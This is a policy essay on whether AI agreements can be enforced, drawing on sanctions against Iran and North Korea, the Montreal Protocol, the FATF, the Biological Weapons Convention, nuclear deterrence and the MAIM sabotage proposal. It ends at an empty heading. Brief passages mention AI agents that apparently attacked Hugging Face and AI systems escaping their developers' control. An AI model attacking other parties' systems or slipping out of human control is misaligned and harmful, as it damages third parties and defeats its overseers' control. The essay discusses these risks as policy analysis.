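Sanctions are much better at causing economic harm than at changing policy. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scholars agreed almost unanimously that sanctions would hurt its economy but would not make it withdraw. Sanctioned countries can also shift their trade to other buyers. China and India's share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26 per cent in 2021 to close to 75 per cent in early 2023.

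Multilateral sanctions have a better record than unilateral ones. Morgan and colleagues, using their stricter definition of success, put the success rates at 51 per cent for multilateral sanctions and 31 per cent for unilateral ones. Some of the difference may arise because governments find it easier to unite against a weak or flagrant violator. Peez (2026), in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide*, adds that sanctions work better when the target depends on the sender and when the aims are narrow and precise. Sanctions are also better at constraining what a target can do than at coercing it to change course, although successful constraint is harder to see.

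Past sanctions also illustrate Thompson's point about the cost of punishing. Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions usually cost the sender little, but partly because senders are large and choose their cases. When the cost rises, governments look for exceptions. Peez reports that in May 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States temporarily waived sanctions on purchases of Russian and even Iranian oil to limit the cost of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

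### Threats that nobody had to carry out

As Thompson pointed out, nobody imposes a sanction when the threat of it works. Records of imposed sanctions therefore mostly cover the targets that were least likely to change their behavior in response.

Suppose ten states consider building nuclear weapons. Eight depend so heavily on American trade and protection that the threat of sanctions stops them. The other two are sanctioned and build the bomb anyway. The threat worked in eight cases out of ten, but the success rate among imposed sanctions is zero.

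*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses data on countries from 1950 to 2000 to argue that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law. Miller finds that sanctions in this later period failed to stop programmes already under way, and that the states that still pursued the bomb were insulated regimes with little to lose from American sanctions. By his count, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

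South Korea and Taiwan both faced dangerous neighbours and had started work on nuclear weapons, but abandoned it because they depended too heavily on the United States to risk a break with it. They are exceptions to the claim that penalties rarely stop weapons programmes already under way, and they suggest that sufficiently dependent states can be made to stop even after they start.

A country that depends on American protection also has less need for its own bomb, so dependence could explain its restraint without any threat. Miller's argument partly answers this objection, because the decline followed a change in American law. But other things changed in those years too, including the spread of the non-proliferation treaty, so it is hard to say how many programmes the threat prevented. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann says the book implies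 that the world would otherwise have far more than nine nuclear powers.

Miller also found that a benefit can make a penalty stronger. A civil nuclear programme gives a state much of the knowledge it needs for a bomb, but Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions, such as the foreign suppliers its power stations may rely on.

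For AI, Miller's findings suggest that a penalty has its best chance of working before a dangerous project begins.

### Iran

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, rather than the inspectors, revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enriched uranium can fuel reactors or, when enriched to about 90 per cent, be used in a bomb. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006.

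The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. None vetoed the four rounds of sanctions the Council passed against Iran between 2006 and 2010, but Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Sanctions on Iran became severe in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, as European refiners had to find other suppliers and Asian buyers reduced their purchases to keep access to American banks.

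In a 2015 deal, Iran limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Peez writes that the joint American and European sanctions that led to the deal are widely regarded as a remarkable success. The deal was still a compromise, because the UN Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether.

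The Iran nuclear deal included a mechanism, known as snapback, to stop a veto from shielding Iran. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member that wanted to punish Iran could veto that vote, while Iran's friends had no way to block the sanctions. The Council normally has to vote to impose sanctions, but under snapback they would return if it did nothing.

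The Iran nuclear deal broke down because compliance did not protect Iran from sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran therefore faced much of the penalty for a breach it had not committed. From 2019 it exceeded the limits step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

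On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. The mechanism worked as its drafters had intended, since no veto could block the sanctions. But Russia and China refused to accept the result as valid, and snapback cannot make a permanent member enforce sanctions.

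The Security Council's difficulties have continued. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. The UN sanctions committee was paralyzed at the time, according to the headline of Kossaify (2026), *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

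By then the inspectors had lost track of the most important material. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know what became of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that it had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. But the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that inspectors also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan.

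Iran says it is meeting its obligations. It refuses access to the bombed sites until the war has definitively ended and its conditions are met, and one of its deputy foreign ministers suggested that the inspection request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

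A broad coalition with a precise demand used sanctions to get a verifiable agreement from Iran, but the agreement came nine years after the UN first imposed them. Military force destroyed buildings much faster, but it also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out, so a later breach would be harder to detect.

### North Korea

In 1992, IAEA inspectors compared their samples from North Korea with the country's declarations and concluded that it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency demanded access to two suspect sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

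The Security Council imposed no sanctions. The United States negotiated a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty again, this time for good.

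The IAEA reported North Korea's breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The first UN sanctions came in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. By then North Korea had the weapon that the sanctions were supposed to prevent, and giving it up would have been much harder than not building it.

In 2017 the UN Security Council sharply tightened its sanctions on North Korea, banning exports of coal, textiles and seafood, among other goods, and limiting fuel imports. The country's recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent the following year. Ordinary North Koreans bore much of the hardship, and the government kept its nuclear weapons.

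UN sanctions on North Korea depended on the cooperation of China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade and fears the country's collapse more than its nuclear weapons. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over missile launches. In March 2024, when North Korea was already supplying it with weapons for the war in Ukraine, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions violations. The United States and ten other countries set up a replacement outside the UN, but it has no power to make binding decisions.

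A veto in the UN Security Council can protect a violator from investigation as well as punishment. The problem would be worse for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are permanent members, so each could block sanctions against itself without relying on an ally.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It penalizes countries that don't join by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. It also restricts trade with those countries in some products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

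Each member's customs service applies the ban, so no council has to vote on it each time. A country outside the protocol can escape the restrictions by showing that it follows the same rules, so it has the assurance a threat needs, that compliance will prevent the penalty. The ban also protects companies in member countries from competitors that would otherwise keep selling the old chemicals. Enforcing it can therefore benefit the country that does so, which is an unusual answer to the sanctioners' dilemma.

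As more countries joined, those that stayed out lost more of their markets. Developing countries also got extra time to comply, and money from a common fund. Every UN member state eventually joined, so the ban has applied to almost no one since. *Lessons for COP30* puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent.

It's hard to know how much of this the trade ban achieved. Industry found affordable substitutes, and rich countries had their own reasons to protect their citizens from skin cancer. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* cites research that treats ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members' interests largely agreed, and uses this to explain their quick success. Downs and colleagues quoted Scott Barrett's doubts about the protocol's depth, but Barrett has also argued that the trade restrictions were vital to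 getting countries to join. The two views are compatible, since the protocol could have required little of the leading producers and still needed a penalty to bring in everyone else.

The protocol is gentler with members that miss their targets. An implementation committee examines the country's data and recommends to the full membership how to respond. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not stop producing CFCs on time, the members restricted its CFC exports but also helped arrange international funding to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000. This approach is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommend, but it keeps a penalty in reserve.

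Scientists later detected a violation without relying on the violator's own reports. In 2018 they announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers then used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. No other country had to impose a trade penalty. The factories were probably breaking Chinese law as well, so the government could act against them without admitting that it had cheated.

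### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its recommendations aren't a treaty, and it cannot fine anyone, yet governments work hard to stay off its lists.

The FATF process starts when experts from other countries evaluate both a state's laws and how well they work in practice. A state with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to correct them. If it fails, the FATF's members can put it on the "grey list" and agree an action plan with it. Evaluators visit to confirm that the state has carried out the plan before the members remove the state from the list. The FATF also keeps a separate blacklist, which includes Iran and North Korea, and calls on other countries to take protective measures against the states on it.

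Banks and investors impose much of the penalty for being grey-listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The FATF does not ask them to cut off grey-listed countries, but a listing makes customers there look riskier and cost more to check. Using data from 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

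That is a huge effect for a public list, and it deserves some caution because countries are often listed when their institutions are already in trouble. A statistical model may not fully separate the effect of that trouble from the effect of listing. An earlier study of cross-border bank flows by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect from blacklisting. The evidence that listed governments respond is firmer. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in 2019 that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing, and she attributes this to pressure from banks.

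In 2018, for example, the FATF grey-listed Pakistan, whose action plans eventually contained 34 items. Pakistan tightened its financial laws and convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism, as its critics had demanded for years. The FATF removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022. These changes may not last, because a government can pass laws to get off a list and then apply them half-heartedly.

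The penalty costs banks little to impose, since avoiding risky customers mostly protects them. It also harms people who did nothing wrong, such as migrants sending money home and charities that lose their bank accounts. And it works badly against very isolated or very powerful countries. Iran and North Korea have spent many years on the blacklist without complying, because other sanctions had already cut them off from most banks. The United States, whose currency and banks everyone needs, has never appeared on either list, although evaluators in 2016 severely criticised its failure to record who really owned companies.

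### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 with no inspectors and no organisation to verify compliance. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council.

The Soviet Union was one of three states entrusted with the official text of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it built a vast secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the laboratory.

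A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately, partly because they did not want to undermine Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The programme had run for most of the convention's first two decades without a formal penalty.

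Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The convention's complaint procedure is also weak. In 2022 Russia used it to accuse the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. When the UN Security Council voted on whether to investigate, only China joined Russia in favour, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

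The American objection has some force, because a small laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next, and inspectors could easily miss the difference. But the lack of verification also hurts states that comply, because they cannot clear themselves of suspicion. AI poses a similar difficulty, since the same computers can run a safety test or train a dangerous model, although the largest data centres are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

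### What the successful penalties had in common

Penalties worked when the target needed something from the countries imposing them. Pakistan needed foreign capital, and South Korea needed American protection. Penalties failed against North Korea, which had already lost most of its ties with the countries trying to punish it and whose main remaining partner did not want to put too much pressure on it.

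Economic pressure could work against most countries and companies developing AI, but probably not against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. A developer in Europe or the Gulf depends heavily on American chips, cloud services and customers, so the United States could hurt it badly. Sanctions could also hurt the United States or China, but neither is likely to give up a technology it considers vital because of them, and both have nuclear weapons. Against these two, the evidence favours penalties that limit what a violator can do over penalties meant to change its mind.

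It also helped when penalties were easy to apply and took effect automatically. Customs officers apply the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and banks react to the FATF's lists without waiting for a diplomatic decision. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was also legally automatic, but it wasn't automatic in practice because Russia and China would have lost something by enforcing the sanctions without getting anything they wanted.

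No AI commitment yet carries a penalty of this kind, though the technology doesn't rule one out. Governments could agree to keep a developer's models out of their markets if it refuses an independent safety evaluation. As with CFCs, the ban would protect companies that paid for the evaluation from rivals that didn't. A public list of these developers might also work if insurers and large customers refused to deal with them. But the FATF can list a country because its members agree on a detailed standard and on who should apply it, and AI evaluators don't yet agree on either. OpenAI's customers also showed little sign of leaving after the break-ins, so a list would need buyers with a legal or financial reason to act on it.

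Penalties also worked better when membership brought something worth keeping. Montreal Protocol members could trade with one another, and poor members could get help with the cost of complying. States that gave up nuclear weapons could buy civil nuclear technology. Signing the Seoul or Paris texts brings no comparable benefit, so a violator could lose only goodwill. Membership benefits are probably the easiest feature to add, because governments and companies control things that others want, including computing power and access to advanced models.

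Even a well-designed penalty could work too slowly to enforce an AI agreement. Iran took years to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and the Montreal Protocol's members could wait five years for Russia to close its factories without losing the ozone layer. A frontier developer needs only months to train its next model, so sanctions that take nine years to produce a deal would come too late.

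## Why does AI have no counterpart to nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence prevents attacks rather than enforcing treaties, and the way states enforced nuclear arms treaties would work poorly for AI. People looking for a way to restrain AI development often turn to nuclear history because nuclear retaliation is about as fast and severe as a penalty can get. It could kill millions of people within an hour, and no council would have to vote on it first.

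### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence prevents a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation with weapons that would survive it. A country that kept all its missiles at a few known sites would tempt a rival to destroy them in a surprise attack. Nuclear powers therefore hide weapons on submarines, and some also move missiles on trucks or bury them in hardened silos. If a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, the remaining 50 can still destroy the centres of 50 cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability.

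A nuclear attack is also hard to mistake for anything else. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and an explosion removes any remaining doubt. Warning systems can be wrong, as in 1983, when a Soviet one reported American missiles that did not exist. But a country whose submarines will survive an attack can wait until it is certain before it responds.

Finally, no gain from a nuclear attack could make up for the damage from retaliation. If detection is certain and an attacker would gain 10 from the attack but lose 10,000 from retaliation, the chance of retaliation only has to exceed one in a thousand to deter the attack. After an attack, a leader might well decide against retaliating, because it cannot bring back the dead and may provoke another strike, but no sane attacker would risk its cities by counting on that.

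Nuclear threats are less credible against small offences. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982, although Britain had nuclear weapons and Argentina had none. Nobody expected Britain to destroy Buenos Aires over the islands. Similarly, nobody would believe an American threat to launch nuclear missiles over an AI training run in Beijing, especially as China could launch its own in return.

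### How the superpowers answered treaty violations

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow limited what each side could build but contained no penalties. Each side watched the other, at first mostly by satellite and later also through inspections, and each could withdraw. If one side caught the other cheating, it could build the banned weapons too.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile about two weeks later. The American response reduced whatever advantage Russia had gained from being the only side with such missiles, but did not save the treaty or make Russia give up its missile.

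The United States could spend five years on the dispute because the Russian missile did not threaten its submarines. Cheating on the number of warheads would not have been urgent either. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If one side had secretly added 10 per cent, the other could still have retaliated with hundreds of its own. A second-strike capability therefore reduced the gain from breaking an arms treaty and gave the other side time to respond.

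A country that falls behind in AI has no comparable reserve of AI power that keeps its value however far ahead its rival gets.

### What would be the matching answer to an AI breach?

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models and one of them secretly continued, the obvious response would be for the other to resume training. This is the AI equivalent of building more missiles, but a missile does harm only if someone launches it or there is an accident. If AI systems can escape their developers' control, further training is itself dangerous, including to the country that resumes it as punishment.

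Whether the threat is credible depends on how far behind the injured country is. As an invented example, suppose each country values winning the race at 30, losing it at −30 and a disaster at −100. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if only the violator races and 25 per cent if both do.

After a breach, a country that stays paused expects to lose 37: 10 from the risk of disaster and 27 from the violator's probable victory. If it resumes with an even chance of winning, the possible gain and loss from the race cancel out and its expected loss falls to 25, so it will resume. But if it has only one chance in ten of catching up, resuming raises its expected loss to 43, so it should stay paused. A violator with a large lead can work out in advance that the other country should stay paused.

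The threat to resume racing may also fail to deter the violator. A government that sees no risk of disaster expects to gain 30 from racing alone and 24 from racing against a distant follower, so the follower's return lowers its expected gain by only 6. Against an equal rival, its expected gain would be zero, so it would have no reason to break the agreement.

A threat to resume racing therefore works best between close rivals, but a close race may also be the most dangerous kind. Stafford and colleagues (2022) model an AI race that combines features of a nuclear arms race and a patent race. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that they found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. They also found that spending more on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

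A violator's lead might be short. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz also covers, describes how Soviet spies got past its security. Ord concludes that key ideas in AI would leak even from a project guarded as closely as Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, and that rival teams would stay close behind. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans did, and a four-year lead in AI would be enormous.

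A treaty could try to limit the damage by letting the injured party match the violator's progress and then requiring both to stop. Arms negotiators could do this by counting missiles, but nobody has an equally good way to measure AI capabilities. The computing power used for training is a rough substitute that doesn't account for improvements in the algorithms.

Other responses to a breach don't require the punishing country to repeat it by returning to racing. Governments could cut off the violator's chips or, under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), sabotage its project, though both options have their own problems.

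Traditional deterrence may still have a place in AI. According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues (2022) suggest that credible threats of retaliation could discourage attacks on essential AI infrastructure and so help rival AI powers coexist. Such threats could protect a data centre from attack, but they would not restrict what its owner trains there.

### Which differences could change?

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Is the difference permanent? |
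|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | Satellites can count missile silos; a nuclear explosion is unmistakable | Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot see what its chips are doing | No, inspections could reduce it |
| Attribution | A missile has a visible launch point, and few states have nuclear weapons | Fairly easy for a data centre, hard for an agent in somebody else's network | Partly |
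| Agreement about the harm | Very broad since Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree | No |
| Civilian value | Limited, and reactors are distinct from warheads | Very large, and often from the same models | Probably |
| Ownership | States | Mostly private companies | No, governments could take more control |
| Speed of change | New weapons usually take years | New models take months | No, but a treaty would have to slow development |
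| Gain from moving first | Small against a rival that can retaliate | Unknown, possibly decisive | Depends on the technology |

Better visibility would help enforcement most, and governments could start improving it now. Baker (2023), whose work Hatz reviews, studied where nuclear verification succeeded and failed. He thinks AI verification could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Hickey (2024) concludes from the INF Treaty that permitted and banned systems need to be easy to tell apart.

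Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. They also see no close nuclear parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, which other people can copy and run without repeating the training. Inspectors might catch a large training run in time, but they could do little about a model whose weights were already online.

Some breaches are harder to attribute than others. A secret data centre has an address and an owner, but an AI agent may give no such clues about who is responsible. OpenAI itself needed a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Better records of agents' actions would help to identify careless developers, but a government that wanted to hide its role could choose not to keep them.

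Agreement about the harm could come quickly after a disaster, as it did after Hiroshima. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the world's unified response to that bombing with the present disagreement over AI. But the superpowers still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons despite the agreement that they were terrible. That agreement made later limits possible, after each side had found that more weapons would not make it safe.

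AI's civilian value is the hardest difference from nuclear weapons to remove. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. A treaty could leave most of those uses alone, much as limits on warheads left nuclear power stations alone. Unlike an arms treaty, it would still be expensive in lost sales, because the models it would most likely restrict are also among those customers most want.

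Private ownership of AI complicates both compliance and punishment. A company might breach an agreement without its government's knowledge, and a threat against the government works only if the government can control the company. Governments can gain that knowledge and control through licensing, inspection or, in the extreme case, nationalisation, so this difference from nuclear weapons should last only as long as they want it to. The US Commerce Department showed some of that power when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5.

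AI development moves too fast to leave much time for a dispute as long as the one over the INF Treaty. A treaty that slowed development would give its members longer to investigate a suspected breach, but once a member had broken away, the others would again have only months to respond.

Experts disagree most about the gain from moving first. An AI Frontiers article argues that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If so, a small lead brings little advantage and rivals have time to respond. The article accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Negotiators can't settle this question, and each side will bargain according to its own guess.

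Existing nuclear weapons limit what a country could gain from a lead in AI. Even with a large lead, neither the United States nor China could conquer the other while its rival could still retaliate. That protection would weaken if AI made it possible to find submarines or disable the networks that command them. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally lack this protection.

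### Is the nuclear analogy misleading?

An AI Frontiers article objects to the basis of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. It describes the nuclear non-proliferation regime (the treaties, inspections and sanctions meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons) as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but the article argues that smugglers already get around the controls on them, that Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and that better algorithms may reduce the need for the best chips.

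It instead proposes modeling AI governance on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that almost every country uses. That approach suits many ordinary uses of AI but is less promising for stopping a dangerous training run, because an airline loses money if foreign airports won't accept its planes, whereas a developer can break a safety standard and still have a working model. Aviation offers a precedent for shutting unsafe models out of a market, since countries can refuse landing rights to airlines they consider unsafe. But losing market access would deter a company that wanted to sell its model far more than a military that wanted to use it.

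Hatz agrees that the differences are large but thinks critics of the analogy misunderstand how people use it. She reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many of them don't propose copying a nuclear institution. They borrow concepts such as stability and deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite old proposals to show that governments once seriously considered radical ideas. She also thinks it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her reply is fair, but her selection favours it because she included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Her review therefore can't show how often the analogy has misled people.

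In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities and no veto could protect a violator from punishment. On paper, its enforcement was far stronger than that of any nuclear treaty since. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They advise against expecting a rival to find an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

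They contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and what each would gain from restraint. This is the most useful part of the analogy for enforcement, because it suggests that states must face a common danger before they will accept penalties that apply to all of them.

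### Could fear of losing control restrain states?

Some people hope that the danger of AI will itself restrain governments. If both governments believed they might lose control of a superintelligent system, each would have a reason to stop even without being threatened. Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* depends on a fear of this kind.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a nuclear precedent. It brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and badly frightened both. Neither side's aims had become friendlier, but within ten months they had agreed on a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test.

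Fear of losing control avoids one problem with threats, which is that someone has to decide to carry them out. An AI system that escaped control would do the damage by itself. But a leader can dismiss this fear much more easily than fear of an enemy's missiles. Having careful engineers won't make those missiles miss, but he can easily assume it will keep an AI system under control. He can even assume that a dangerous technology is safer in his country's hands than in a rival's.

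It is also possible to share the fear without sharing a remedy. American and Chinese officials came close to this in 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

In September Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang, "The whole thing is a hoax," and said that the United States had to beat China. He was more cautious when he addressed other leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements". He wanted to manage those elements very carefully, but in the same speech he rejected "globalist regulation".

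Bessent came closer to describing a danger that both countries face. In prepared remarks on 10 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" and of preventing a misunderstanding between the two systems. He did not suggest that either side slow down, and he warned against illusions about their differences.

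China's foreign ministry was at first hostile to the September calls for a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). But the next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He also pointed to a new Chinese framework on AI safety, which, according to Mint, stresses the need to watch for progress that could exceed people's ability to control it.

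Xi made a similar point to Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should learn from each other's strengths rather than guard against each other.

These statements show that both governments are willing to talk about human control, but not that either would give up progress to preserve it. The two governments' texts on the September dialogue and incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that one has "SI" where the other has "AI", and neither passage mentions a limit on development. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi went further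 in Shenzhen, but doesn't say what the guardrails are. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement. "Minimum guardrails" may refer to the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described the next day.

China's rejection of the slowdown calls leaves open whether it would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally, since nobody has publicly offered it one. If Chinese developers are behind, a pause by American companies would give them time to catch up, so Beijing had some reason to welcome the idea. But the calls came with demands for tighter curbs on Chinese AI companies. The state-backed Global Times, in an editorial that Mint quotes, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of trying to use technological barriers to hold back China's AI. Moscow made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

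A government's actions are better evidence of what it fears than its speeches, because actions usually require it to give something up. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule was meant to hold back Chinese developers and did not limit what American developers could train. A government that mainly feared losing control of AI would have reason to restrain its own companies too, so the rule is easier to explain as fear of losing the AI race.

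## Could the threat of sabotage deter a dangerous AI project?

If retaliation would come too late to punish a state that had already won an AI race, its rivals could instead threaten to stop it from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) builds on this idea with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

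### What the proposal says

Hendrycks and his co-authors start from fears much like those in *The Manhattan Trap*. A rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, so other states have reason to act before the rival's project succeeds.

The clearest trigger for action is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as AI research and development that is fully autonomous rather than AI-assisted. The responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to back down.

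*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by Delaney, separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that the threat of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone (or China, if the roles are reversed). The recommendation is that the two countries make this standoff more stable and develop AI slowly under it. Hendrycks and his colleagues defended both, and wrote that states were already approaching such a standoff. That claim is about incentives, so it could be true even if no government had announced a deterrence policy.

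Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, whereas MAIM works mostly by making the forbidden act likely to fail, which strategists call denial. In the earlier inequality, punishment raises the violator's loss, C, and denial lowers its expected gain, B. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and would spend 10 on the project. If it fears no other penalty, it will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it.

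The threshold is high because a government that tries and fails ends up in nearly the same position as if it had never tried. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within weeks of the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. If protection raised the project's cost from 10 to 30, a 70 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter it.

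### A line both sides can recognise

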